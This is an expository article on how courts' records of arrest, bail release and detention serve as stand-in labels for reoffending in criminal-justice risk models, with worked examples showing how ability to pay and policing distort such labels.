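# Bail release and other stand-ins for recidivism as training labels in criminal-justice prediction

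## Recidivism, court records and what a prediction model learns from

Recidivism means committing a new offence after an earlier arrest, conviction or release. Courts and parole boards in the United States try to forecast it, many of them with statistical tools that use a person's age and criminal record to estimate how likely that person is to be arrested again or miss a court date. Developers build these tools by fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes. But records do not reliably show who reoffended, because many offences never come to police attention and an arrest does not prove that the person did anything. Developers therefore use a recorded event, usually a new arrest, as a substitute for reoffending, and the finished tool predicts that event.

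Other events can stand in for reoffending as a training label. One is a defendant's release or detention before trial, which is an odd substitute because a court decides on release before the defendant has had much chance to reoffend. Knowing how a criminal case proceeds and which records it produces helps in comparing this label with the alternatives.

### One case, from arrest to disposition

Suppose police arrest a man on suspicion of burglary. By the time this first record exists, somebody has noticed the burglary, and the police have heard of it and settled on a suspect. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System*, the authorities do not respond to most crime because so much of it goes undiscovered or unreported, and even a known crime often ends without an arrest. The opposite error also occurs, when police arrest someone and later determine that no crime took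 place.

The arrest leaves an entry with a date and a suspected offence. A prosecutor then decides whether to file formal charges. If the prosecutor declines, the man must go free, and his record shows an arrest but no charge. If the prosecutor files, a court case opens with its own list of charges, which the prosecutor can later drop.

The man must now appear before a judge or magistrate without unnecessary delay. At this first hearing the judge tells him the charges, decides whether there is probable cause to hold him, and often decides whether he will wait at home or in jail until the case ends. The names of hearings vary from place to place. The City of New York's *Anatomy of the criminal justice system* uses "arraignment" for the hearing at which the judge determines bail, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics uses it for a later hearing at which the defendant enters a plea.

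*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes hears from the defence about the person's job, family and years in the area. By law, the judge must consider the risk that the person will miss court and the risk of a new crime. The judge can then accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return, or require a cash bond, which the person must deposit before leaving. In the 1,891 cases the paper analyses, judges chose signature bonds 1,410 times and cash bonds 481 times. Judges can also attach conditions such as supervision or drug testing, and many jurisdictions let them detain people they consider dangerous.

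Pretrial release means being free between arrest and the end of the case. Money bail is a sum that a defendant must pay or pledge to be released. The court file contains the bail order, and jail records show the dates on which the defendant entered and left. These records can suggest different outcomes, since a defendant who is given a $500 cash bond but doesn't have $500 stays in jail.

A released defendant has court dates to keep, and missing one is recorded as a failure to appear (FTA). He also accumulates time at risk, the days on which he is free and police could arrest him again. A rearrest is a new arrest, or a new charge after arrest, recorded within a set period. A defendant who stays in jail has no time at risk and almost no way to produce either record. Statisticians use the term selective labels when outcomes are visible only for the people whom an earlier decision released. A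 "no rearrest" entry for a man who spent the whole period in jail is an indeterminate label, because it results from his detention and does not show what he would have done outside.

A felony may go through a preliminary hearing and a grand jury, which can issue an indictment. Misdemeanours and some felonies proceed on a written accusation from the prosecutor. The defendant pleads guilty, sometimes after negotiation, goes to trial, or has the case dismissed. Some defendants, often those without a prior record, can avoid a conviction by completing a programme such as drug treatment. The outcome that ends the case is called its disposition. Federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, define criminal history information as notations of arrests, detentions and formal charges, together with their dispositions, which include acquittal, sentencing and release. The Code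 of Federal Regulations (2010) calls for states to add a disposition to an arrest record within 90 days, so a researcher who pulls the data early may find arrests with no disposition recorded yet.

Every entry in the resulting file documents an official act or an appearance in court. The burglary itself is not in it.

### What a risk tool predicts

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that estimates the chance of FTA, rearrest or another outcome. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, count hundreds of these tools in use for decisions on bail, sentencing, probation and parole. Developers usually pick factors that correlate with the outcome in past data, give each factor points according to the strength of the correlation, and add up the points. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 figure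 that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use such tools.

The Public Safety Assessment, which the Dane County judge received in a randomly chosen half of cases, is typical. It uses nine factors from a person's criminal history, mainly prior convictions and missed court dates, plus age. It produces a six-point score for failure to appear (FTA), a six-point score for "new criminal activity" and a yes/no flag for new violent criminal activity. The researchers counted FTA within a year in 29.4% of the cases, new criminal activity in 27.7% and new violent criminal activity in 5.7%. "Criminal activity" refers to conduct, but a study like this can count only conduct that reaches an official record.

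Developers build such tools with supervised learning. They assemble a table with one row for each past defendant. Most columns are features, such as age and number of prior convictions. One column is the label, the value to be predicted, for instance 1 for a rearrest within two years and 0 for none. A training procedure adjusts the model to bring its outputs closer to the labels, and the developers then test the model on rows left out of training.

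*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes the features and outcome a developer cares about, X and Y, from the versions recorded in the dataset, X′ and Y′. The developer wants a function from X to Y, but training produces one from X′ to Y′. If Y′ is rearrest, a well-fitted score of 0.3 means that about 30 in 100 similar people had a new arrest on record. The score does not directly measure how many of them offended.

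Testing a model on held-back data does not reveal that a record has been substituted for reoffending, because the held-back data has the same kind of label. Developers call these labels "ground truth" because they treat them as correct, whether or not they are. Common fairness measures rely on the same labels. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags as high risk, but in practice "without the outcome" means without the record. A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group, and that rate is also calculated from records.

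### Constructs and their stand-ins

Social scientists have established terms for describing this gap, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought them to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is something a researcher wants to know but cannot observe directly, such as whether a person would commit a crime if released. The researcher has to link the construct to something observable, and the assumptions behind that link make up a measurement model. A proxy outcome is a recorded event used in place of the construct.

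Their example of a construct with a poor proxy is socioeconomic status (SES), which combines a person's income, wealth, education and employment. A researcher who measures SES by income alone assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the two are the same. An artist with a large inheritance and small earnings then ranks near the bottom in SES.

Recidivism is also measured through a stand-in. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), gives people risk scores from one to ten. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". The public COMPAS dataset covers people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes such data as an "observed space" that imperfectly represents the "construct space" of criminal behaviour.

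Failure to appear (FTA) is also an imperfect measure of flight. US courts accept preventing flight as a ground for pretrial detention, and people in the field often describe an FTA score as a measure of "flight risk". But Bao and colleagues note that FTA generally covers every missed appearance, including those caused by work shifts, scheduling and lack of transport. The label therefore doesn't distinguish someone who overslept from someone who fled the state.

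### Random error and error that depends on the group

The harm a proxy does depends on the pattern of its errors. Jacobs and Wallach begin with the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating profiles, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. A larger sample of profiles makes the estimates more precise, but they remain too high and exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

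Suresh and Guttag made the same distinction in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper. They wrote that if measurement only adds random noise, then with enough data the model ends up the same as one trained on correct measurements. Problems come from "differential measurement error", where a proxy arises differently in different groups. The 2021 revision rightly omits the claim about random noise, which is too strong for yes/no labels. An error in a true 0 can only turn it into a 1, so the errors cannot average out to zero for each person.

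A little algebra shows what happens instead. Let p be the chance that people with certain features reoffend. Let a be the chance that a person who reoffends gets a rearrest label, and b the chance that a person who does not reoffend gets one anyway. The model then learns

r = a·p + b·(1 − p).

Suppose a clerk flips one label in ten at random, so that a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. A true risk of 20% becomes 26%, and a true risk of 60% becomes 58%. The estimates are wrong, but people are still ranked correctly. Or suppose that police catch exactly half of all reoffenders, whoever they are, and arrest nobody by mistake. Every estimate is then half the true risk, and the ranking is still correct.

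Now suppose that a, the share of reoffenders the police catch, differs between two neighbourhoods with the same 40% rate of reoffending. If police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second, the model learns rates of 20% and 10%. It then ranks people in the first neighbourhood as higher risk only because policing differs. Ten times as much data from the same source would only make the 20% and 10% estimates more precise.

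Suresh and Guttag make the same point with a story about two models. A medical researcher finds that a model misses heart attacks in women, adds more women's records to the training data, and the model improves. A colleague finds that a hiring model gives women lower scores and tries the same fix, but it has no effect because the labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

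Measurement bias is systematic error that arises because the recorded variable differs from the construct. Label bias is measurement bias in the label, with error rates that differ between groups or vary with a person's features. Suresh and Guttag attribute such differences to how closely each group is watched and how accurately observations are recorded. They give the example of arrest, where police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the relationship between crime and arrest is different there.

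### Outcomes, inputs and confounders

Measurement error can also occur in the features, where its consequences are milder than in the label. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this feature bias and gives the example of a black defendant who is likely to have more drug arrests than a comparable white defendant, and so gets a higher risk estimate than he should. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, the data will show that a given number of past arrests goes with less reoffending in one group than in the other, and a model that takes the group into account can discount the arrests accordingly. With a biased label there are no accurate outcomes to correct against, which is why the paper describes label bias as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

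The term "measurement bias" has another use, which is easy to confuse with these. In *Dissecting Causal Biases*, Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023) imagine an employer accused of choosing candidates by political belief. Socioeconomic status is a confounder in the example because it influences both a candidate's politics and their chance of selection, so the analyst must adjust for it to isolate the effect of politics. But it has not been measured, so the analyst adjusts for postal code instead. Binkytė and colleagues call the remaining error measurement bias.

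In a linear model with standardized variables, the error left after adjusting for postal code is βγ(1 − λ²)/(1 − λ²β²), where β is the effect of SES on political belief, γ its effect on selection and λ its effect on postal code. If β and γ are both 0.5, the error is 0.25 without adjustment. Adjusting for a postal code with λ = 0.8 reduces it to about 0.11, and adjusting for a perfect proxy (λ = 1) would remove it.

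The outcome in this example is whether the employer selected the candidate, which is exactly what the analyst wants to know, and it is recorded correctly. The proxy for socioeconomic status (SES) makes the estimate of discrimination inaccurate, and a better measure of SES would fix that. But a better measure of SES would not correct the labels in a court dataset that uses rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

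### The records on offer

A developer who wants to predict reoffending cannot observe new offences directly, but can look for a later arrest, charge or conviction, the same stages used to follow the burglary suspect's case. A flowchart on the California Attorney General's website shows that a case can end before conviction because no arrest is made, the suspect is released without prosecution, or the charges are dropped or dismissed.

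Each later record is stricter than the one before. Arrest records capture the most offences, but also the most innocent people. Conviction records exclude many mistaken arrests, but they also miss real offences where witnesses did not come forward or the prosecutor agreed to a treatment programme. Convictions also take longer, so a short follow-up period will miss those that come after it ends. Because police, prosecutors and judges all exercise discretion, a conviction label can contain errors from each of them.

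Release before trial is part of the old case, the burglary, rather than a further step on this route. The judge usually rules on it within days of the burglary arrest. Records of arrest, charge and conviction for a new offence are at least based on some later event, however inaccurate they are. A release entry reflects the judge's forecast of what the man might do, along with the bail amount and whether he could raise it.

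## How ability to pay decides who is released before trial

A defendant waits for trial at home if the judge releases him without payment, or if the judge sets bail and somebody pays it. He waits in jail if the judge refuses bail, or if the judge sets bail and nobody pays it. A dataset that records release only as yes or no combines these four cases into two, so its users cannot tell the judge's decision from the defendant's ability to pay.

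### One city's cases, route by route

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) uses 165,000 cases that a large urban prosecutor's office brought against adults accused of nonviolent offences between 2010 and 2015. Judges could release a defendant on his own recognizance, meaning on a promise to return, or set money bail. The law there let judges consider the risk that he would miss court, but not any danger to the public.

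Judges chose recognizance for 69% of defendants and bail for the other 31%. Of those given bail, 45% eventually got out. The overall chance of release was therefore

0.69 + 0.31 × 0.45 ≈ 0.83.

The remaining 17%, about 28,000 cases, stayed in jail although a judge had set bail. The judges' orders separated the 69% from the 31%, and payment then split the 31% into 14% who got out and 17% who did not. Some of the 14% may have been released because a judge later lowered or dropped the bail. A release field groups the 14% with the 69%, even though judges had given the 14% the same kind of order as the 17%.

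Of the defendants released on recognizance, 15% missed a court date. Jung and colleagues give a rate of 9% for the bail group, but their overall rate of 13% is only possible if the 9% counts everyone given bail, including the 55% who stayed in jail and could hardly miss court. Among those who got out, the rate is about 20%, somewhat higher than for people released on recognizance, which fits the idea that judges set bail for defendants they considered riskier.

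### How many people stay in jail with bail set

Federal figures for more serious cases show a larger role for money. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009* (2013) covers the 75 largest US counties. In 2009, 62% of felony defendants there were released before their cases ended, 34% stayed in jail with bail set, and judges denied bail to 4%. So about nine in ten detained defendants had bail set. In an earlier Bureau analysis of felony cases over several years, the share was five in six.

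*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) uses 256,253 felony and misdemeanour cases from Philadelphia (2010–2014) and Miami-Dade County (2006–2014). The median bail was $6,000, and 57% of the defendants given money bail met it. Of the people who stayed in jail, 97% had been given money bail. The table compares the three samples, and its last column is calculated from the paper's summary figures.

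| Route | Jung and colleagues: one city, nonviolent cases | Bureau of Justice Statistics: 75 counties, felonies | Arnold and colleagues: Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, no payment required | 69% | 24% | 32% |
| Out after money bail | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| In jail with money bail set | 17% | 34% | 29% |
| In jail, no money bail set | none listed | 4% | 1% |

The last column understates how many people can pay. In Miami-Dade, 30% of defendants posted bail right after arrest, without a bail hearing. Arnold and colleagues had to exclude them because no judge had ruled on them.

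The chance of release falls as bail rises. In the 2009 felony data, 71% of defendants with bail under $5,000 were released, against 27% of those with bail of $50,000 or more. The median bail was $6,000 for defendants who were released and $25,000 for those who were not.

### Bail amounts and incomes

Most defendants do not need the whole sum, because they can pay a commercial bondsman a fee, typically 10% of the bail, and the bondsman guarantees the rest. The bondsman keeps the fee, whereas a defendant who pays the court in full gets the money back if he attends his hearings.

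To estimate what people in jail could afford, Rabuy and Kopf (2016), in *Detaining the Poor*, used a 2002 federal survey of jail inmates and selected those aged 23 to 39 who had not met their bail. In 2015 dollars, this group's median income before arrest was $15,109 a year, less than half the median for people of similar ages outside jail. For men the medians were $15,598 in jail and $39,600 outside, and for women $11,071 and $22,704. Black women in jail had the lowest median, $9,083, and white men the highest, $18,283.

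A typical felony bail of $10,000 was about eight months' income for the people in this group, and 37% of them earned less than $10,000 a year. The bondsman's fee would have been $1,000, or a little over three weeks' income. At $25,000, the median bail for felony defendants who stayed in jail, the fee is $2,500, or two months' income. The fee is easier to raise than the full bail, but still hard to find within days from a cell. The Prison Policy Initiative, the advocacy group that published the study, has since restated the incomes in 2024 dollars. The jailed group's median is under $20,000, compared with $41,610 for their peers outside jail, but the $25,000 bail figure has not been updated from 2009.

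These numbers have weaknesses, several of which Rabuy and Kopf acknowledge. The survey is old, and it mixes people awaiting trial with people already convicted. It recorded income in the month before arrest, which Rabuy and Kopf multiplied by twelve, so someone who had just lost a job appears to have been poor all year. A bigger problem is that they compared people who had not made bail with the general population rather than with defendants who had. If most people who get arrested are poor, most of those left in jail will be poor too, whether or not money kept them there.

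### Inability to pay and judged risk

A defender of money bail can fairly object that a judge who thinks a man is likely to flee or commit a new crime may set bail high, perhaps deliberately at more than he can pay. The man is then detained because of the judge's opinion of him, and his inability to pay is only the means. Arnold and colleagues cite a bail judge who told the broadcaster NPR that elected judges feel great pressure to detain people and end up setting high bail instead of releasing them.

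The 2009 felony figures support the objection. Of defendants with no prior convictions, 75% were released before trial, compared with 41% of those with ten or more. Formal refusals of bail explain almost none of the difference, since judges denied bail to 3% of the first group and 4% of the second. But 21% of the first group and 55% of the second stayed in jail with bail set. Among defendants who had to post money to be released, 68% of those with no prior convictions did so, compared with 30% of those with ten or more. So courts kept people with long records in jail mainly through money bail. Defendants with ten convictions may well have both higher bail and less money to pay it, and the tables do not show how much each contributed.

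Judges' assessments of risk also partly reflect poverty. Arnold and colleagues list employment and living situation among the factors judges consider when assessing flight risk. An unemployed man in unstable housing may be ordered to pay bail because of his circumstances and then fail to pay for the same reasons. Lawyers also matter. Rabuy and Kopf cite a Baltimore study in which defendants with a lawyer at the bail stage spent a median of two days in jail, compared with nine for those without one.

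The judges' orders also did not follow risk closely. Jung and colleagues estimated each defendant's chance of missing court from age and past failures to appear. Judges released high-risk young defendants with four or more missed court dates on recognizance about half the time, the same rate as for low-risk older defendants with one missed date. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants on recognizance and others only 50%. The researchers estimated that a simple points rule based on age and missed dates could have raised the share released on recognizance from 69% to 84%, while the failure-to-appear rate rose from 13.3% to 13.6%. That estimate assumes the judges were not acting on useful information missing from the data. The researchers checked this assumption in several ways, including by repeating the analysis for each judge, and concluded that their findings held.

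Differences between judges also help separate the effect of money from the effect of risk. Bail judges in Philadelphia work rotating shifts, and those in Miami-Dade take turns working weekends, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant meets. Arnold and colleagues checked that lenient and strict judges in the same court and period saw defendants with similar records and charges. Some of these judges require money more often than others. The type of bail order a borderline defendant receives therefore depends on the rota, while his riskiness is the same whichever judge he gets.

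For such borderline defendants, receiving a non-monetary order instead of money bail raised the chance of release by about 45 percentage points if they were white and 48 if they were black. Risk cannot explain this increase, because the comparison holds it constant on average. This is the strongest evidence here that the demand for payment itself keeps people in jail.

The result applies to borderline cases, so we can infer little from it about someone accused of murder, whom almost every judge would detain. A judge who often requires money may also set larger amounts or impose other conditions, and the estimate could include some of the effects of those choices. The court files include a defendant's zip code but not his income, so the study does not show how the effect varies between richer and poorer people. Some defendants may have had the money but kept it for rent. Still, someone with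 $6,000 in savings can meet the median bail in these two places, while someone with nothing needs help from family or a bondsman, so income very likely affects who pays.

### Racial gaps in who gets money bail

In the same two places, black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail. Among those given money bail, black defendants had bail set $9,923 higher on average. Black defendants were also 2.4 percentage points more likely to stay in jail until their cases ended.

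These are unadjusted averages, and the two groups faced different mixes of charges. About 53% of black defendants and 46% of white defendants were charged with a felony (calculated from the study's summary figures). Higher bail for more serious charges could explain part of the gap without any bias by judges.

To test for bias, Arnold and colleagues looked at defendants who were only just released. If a judge applies the same risk threshold to everyone, borderline white and black defendants should be rearrested at the same rate after release. If the judge is stricter with black defendants, borderline white defendants will be rearrested more often, because the judge has accepted more risk from them. Using the rotation of judges to isolate borderline cases, the researchers estimated that borderline white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely than borderline black defendants to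 be rearrested before their cases ended. They concluded that judges were biased against black defendants. The standard error is 8.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a very small gap to one of more than 35 points.

Judges might also have caused a gap by overestimating how much black defendants could pay. If so, a non-monetary order should help black defendants much more than white ones. Arnold and colleagues found no support for this explanation because the two effects, 45 and 48 points, were close.

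Readers may see larger gaps, of 11.2 points and $14,376, attributed to the same study. These come from a draft that Arnold and colleagues circulated in May 2017, and the November version replaced them after the sample shrank from 287,003 cases to 256,253. The draft counted defendants as released only if they got out within three days of the bail hearing. By that definition, 50.6% were released, and 31% of those given money bail met it. In the later version, which had no three-day limit, the figures were 69.8% and 57%. The change of sample may explain some of the difference, but the time limit plainly matters, because a quarter of the released defendants in the 2009 felony data took more than a week to get out.

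A clearly defined field can still contain errors. In the November version, about 4% of the defendants recorded as detained also have a recorded rearrest before the end of the case, which the researchers point out should be impossible. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions.

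### New bail laws change what "released" means

The meaning of a release field can change even when the release rate barely does. Between 1990 and 2009, 62% to 64% of felony defendants in large counties were released before their cases ended in every year the Bureau of Justice Statistics studied except 2004 (57%) and 2006 (58%). Over the same period, the share of releases that involved financial conditions rose from 37% to 61%, almost entirely because of commercial bail bonds. A "yes" in the field usually meant in 1990 that a court had released the defendant without payment, but by 2009 it usually meant that someone had put up money or property.

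Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail completely when the Pretrial Fairness Act took full effect in September 2023. Before then, a defendant could leave jail by paying the court 10% of his bail, which the court returned, less a small charge, if he kept his court dates. Now a prosecutor who wants someone detained must petition the judge, who applies a three-part test to the facts of the case. According to a *Chicago Reader* report quoted in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), prosecutors' data show that judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, ordered detention in about 64% of the cases where prosecutors requested it in 2025. Volunteers who watched hearings on 28 days in May and June of that year saw judges grant about three-quarters of the requests, while the official figure for those two months was about two-thirds.

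Before Illinois ended cash bail, a "detained" entry could mean that a defendant lacked a few hundred dollars. It now means that a prosecutor asked for detention and a judge agreed. A defendant's money no longer directly affects whether he is detained, although his circumstances can still affect what the prosecutor requests and how the judge sees him. *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that racial and economic disparities persist in Cook County, particularly among people charged with gun possession.

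The number of people in jail has changed less than the reasons for holding them. Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, report that in the first year of the Pretrial Fairness Act, average jail populations fell by 14% in Cook and other urban counties and by 25% in rural ones. The numbers then rebounded, though in July 2025 the statewide total of people in jail before trial was still below its level before the law. The Coalition to End Money Bond, which campaigned for the law, reports in *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) that pretrial jailing remained below 2023 levels this September. Tabor and Kapoor (2026), who are critical of the law, point in *Three things to know three years later* to an increase in new charges in Cook County while crime fell nationally, though more charges do not necessarily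 mean more offending. Anyone building a dataset from Illinois records from 2021 to 2025 will find two different kinds of detention recorded under one name and distinguishable only by date.

New Jersey judges have rarely set money bail since January 2017. They consult the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based risk tool that the Dane County judge also used, so a model trained on their release decisions would partly learn to reproduce that tool's scores.

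Federal policy has since turned against such reforms. In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to list places that had substantially ended cash bail, and told agencies to identify federal funds they could withdraw from those places. If a state on the list brings cash bail back, ability to pay will again help determine who counts as released in its data. In a companion order for Washington, D.C., where local courts release most defendants without payment, he told federal officials to pursue federal charges and pretrial detention where the law allows. Defendants whom prosecutors move to federal court under that policy face different detention rules, and their cases move to a different court's records.

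## What goes wrong when release or detention is the training label

Suppose a developer wants to predict who will reoffend and has court data showing whether each defendant was released or detained. Because judges try to detain people they think are dangerous, the developer codes detention as 1 and release as 0, trains a model on these labels and treats its output as a risk score. But many defendants stay in jail for lack of money, so the score also reflects whether a defendant can afford bail.

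### The ability-to-pay formula

Let D = 1 mean that a defendant stayed in jail. Let b now stand for the chance that the judge sets money bail, and a(s) for the chance that a defendant of economic status s can pay it. To keep things simple, assume that judges never refuse bail outright and that they set it equally often for poor and better-off defendants. A defendant then stays in jail only if the judge sets bail and nobody pays:

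P(D = 1 | s) = b(1 − a(s)).

With enough data, a model that has each person's status among its inputs learns exactly this number. Dividing the figure for the poor by the figure for the better-off cancels b and leaves

(1 − a(poor)) / (1 − a(better-off)).

Reoffending does not appear in this ratio. The judge's opinion of the defendants affects b, which raises or lowers both groups' scores together. The gap between the groups comes entirely from money.

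Suppose that 30% of each group would reoffend if released. The judges have some skill, and set bail for 60% of the people who would reoffend and 40% of those who would not. So b is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 in both groups. If 40% of the poor and 90% of the better-off can pay, the share who stay in jail is

0.46 × 0.6 = 27.6% of the poor, and 0.46 × 0.1 = 4.6% of the better-off.

Poor defendants get the "risky" label six times as often as better-off defendants, although their true risk is the same. Of the poor defendants who would commit no crime, 24% stay in jail and get the label (0.4 × 0.6), compared with 6% of the better-off defendants who would reoffend (0.6 × 0.1). The first group is therefore four times as likely to be labeled risky as the second.

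These payment rates are invented, but with equal numbers of poor and better-off defendants they average 65%, not far from the 57% who met their money bail in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade.

The model would pass a calibration test because its scores, 27.6% for poor defendants and 4.6% for better-off ones, match the rates at which the two groups stay in jail. A cut-off would exaggerate the difference. If a court treated every score above 10% as high risk, it would flag all the poor defendants and none of the better-off ones.

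Relaxing the assumptions changes the gap. If judges also refused bail to 4% of each group, as they did with felony defendants in large counties in 2009, the shares in jail would be 31.6% and 8.6%, a ratio of 3.7 instead of 6. Refusals shrink the ratio because they don't depend on money. Judges could also fit the amount to the defendant's means. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021) cites a Pennsylvania rule under which magistrates in Allegheny County should not set cash bail without checking the defendant's finances and finding the amount reasonable. If every magistrate did this well, poor and better-off defendants would pay equally often and the ratio would be 1. But the paper also reports that bail hearings in Philadelphia generally last one to three minutes, which leaves little time to check anyone's finances.

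### Why dropping race or income from the inputs does not fix it

The error spreads to any group that is poorer than average. Take two racial groups of equal size, one 70% poor and the other 30% poor, and suppose that race has no effect on reoffending, on the judge or on payment once we know a person's status. The shares labelled risky are

0.7 × 27.6% + 0.3 × 4.6% = 20.7%, and 0.3 × 27.6% + 0.7 × 4.6% = 11.5%.

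Deleting the race column does not fix this if income is still in the data. Race added nothing to the predictions once the model included income, so each person gets the same score as before and the group averages are still 20.7% and 11.5%. Deleting income and keeping race gives everyone in a racial group that group's average score, so the averages don't change either.

Deleting both still leaves other columns that correlate with poverty. The Pennsylvania dataset that Williams and Kolter assembled from public court dockets includes the type of attorney, along with the median income and poverty rate of the defendant's zip code. Public defenders represented 82% of the defendants in their Philadelphia sample and 51% in Allegheny County. If 80% of the poor and 20% of the better-off in the worked example have a public defender, a model with attorney type as its only input would score people with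 a public defender at 23.0% and everyone else at 9.2%. The two racial groups would average 17.8% and 14.4%. The racial gap would shrink from 9.2 points to 3.3, but adding zip code would widen it again. Deleting every column that correlates with poverty would probably mean deleting employment and criminal record too, and the labels would still be wrong.

The calculation has also been kind to the judges in assuming that b is the same for everyone. Williams and Kolter tested this for the 50 busiest magistrates in their data. Their model separates the decision to require cash from the defendant's chance of getting out, as the formula does, and treats each magistrate as weighing the harm of a missed court date against the harm of jailing someone who cannot pay. The ratio of these two costs is τ. A magistrate requires cash if

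τ × (reduction in the chance of missing court) ≥ chance that the defendant cannot pay.

The median τ was 19.5 for black defendants and 8.8 for white ones. If a defendant certainly cannot pay, the right-hand side is 1. Under this rule, a magistrate with the median τ would then require cash if it cut the chance of a missed court date by at least about 5 percentage points for a black defendant, or about 11 for a white one.

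The model assumes that magistrates care only about attendance. If they also worried about new crimes, and more about new crimes by one group, τ would reflect that too. The model also leaves out the amount of bail, which varied too much between similar cases to model. If judges are more willing to demand cash from one group than from another at equal risk, the two errors multiply. In the worked example, setting bail a fifth more often for the poorer racial group would raise its share of "risky" labels from 20.7% to 24.8%.

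### Five ways to label people in jail

A more careful developer might replace the detention label with something released defendants do, such as missing a court date. But the developer still has to label the detained defendants or leave them out. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling them, using 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. The study predicts failure to appear, but the same problem applies to reoffending because jail prevents both.

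Steging and Zbiegień classified a label as indeterminate because of detention whenever a judge denied bail. Only 0.01% of these defendants missed court, typically because of an extreme event such as escape or death. The category also includes cases of unpaid or partly paid bail, because 99.3% of defendants in those cases appeared, mostly from jail. It also includes cases in which a court revoked bail for reasons other than a missed court date. Labels count as determinate if the defendant posted bail, met other conditions of release, or lost the bail by failing to appear.

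Classifying "bond terminated" cases as having indeterminate labels looks doubtful. The stated reason is that these defendants were typically in jail. But many of them were probably free, because about 6.2% missed court, compared with 3.8% in the whole dataset and 0.7% of people with unpaid bail.

The five methods were:

- Keep the recorded label, which assumes that a detained defendant who came to court would also have come from home.
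- Label every indeterminate case as a failure to appear. This is "detention as failure", and it assumes that the judge correctly foresaw a missed date.
- Leave the indeterminate cases out, which is harmless only if they are a random sample.
- Leave them out, but give extra weight to released defendants whose records resemble those of detained ones.
- Fill in each missing label from the 52 most similar determinate cases.

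Steging and Zbiegień applied each method to logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and to random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. They removed the bail type, amount and status from the inputs because a judge would not have these before deciding. They kept race and sex, arguing that without them the model would rely on correlated features instead. Since few defendants missed court, they built 25 balanced training sets, each combining the same missed appearances with a different batch of kept appearances. They set aside 18,147 cases for testing.

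The labelling method changed the predictions more than the type of model did. Keeping the recorded labels, counting detention as failure, and filling in labels from similar cases each produced a clearly different spread of predicted probabilities. Weighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving cases out. The labelling method also changed which features were most important in the XGBoost model. Nine features were in the top 15 under all five methods, while another twelve were there under only one, two or three. The type of attorney was in the top three every time, which might reflect what different lawyers do for their clients or might partly reflect wealth.

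Accuracy was poor throughout, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement with the labels and 0 is no better than chance. Scores ranged from 9.8 to 11.5 on determinate cases and from 0.2 to 2.8 on indeterminate cases. Steging and Zbiegień warn against reading much into either range. The determinate cases are an unrepresentative sample, and on the indeterminate cases a model that correctly judges that a detained man would have fled is marked wrong, because he was brought to court from custody. They write that keeping the recorded labels did worst on determinate cases, but in their table treating detention as failure has the lowest score with all three model types. The scores are too close together for a developer to use them to choose a labelling method, even though the choice changes what the model predicts for individual people.

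The study leaves the effect on fairness measures to future work, but the worked example gives an idea of it. If the records capture every offence by a released person, each group's apparent risk depends on how the developer accounts for the people in jail.

| Treatment of detained defendants | Apparent risk, poor | Apparent risk, better-off |
|---|---|---|
| Use detention itself as the label | 27.6% | 4.6% |
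| Label them as not reoffending | 19.2% | 28.2% |
| Label them as reoffending | 46.8% | 32.8% |
| Leave them out | 26.5% | 29.6% |
| True rate of reoffending if released | 30% | 30% |

Labelling detained people as not reoffending makes the poor look safer than the better-off, because jail kept more of the poor from committing a recorded offence. Labelling all detained people as reoffending makes the poor look much more dangerous. Leaving detained people out is the most accurate option in this example, but only because the judges are not very good at telling who would reoffend. If the judges were better at this, the people they detained would differ more from those they released, and the error from leaving them out would grow.

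Steging and Zbiegień consider both extreme labellings questionable for prediction, but suggest that they could serve as lower and upper bounds in sensitivity tests. In the example, the true rate of 30% does lie within the bounds, which are 19.2% and 46.8% for the poor and 28.2% and 32.8% for the better-off. The width of each range equals the share of the group in jail, so the rate for the poor is much less certain, and a single risk score does not show that difference.

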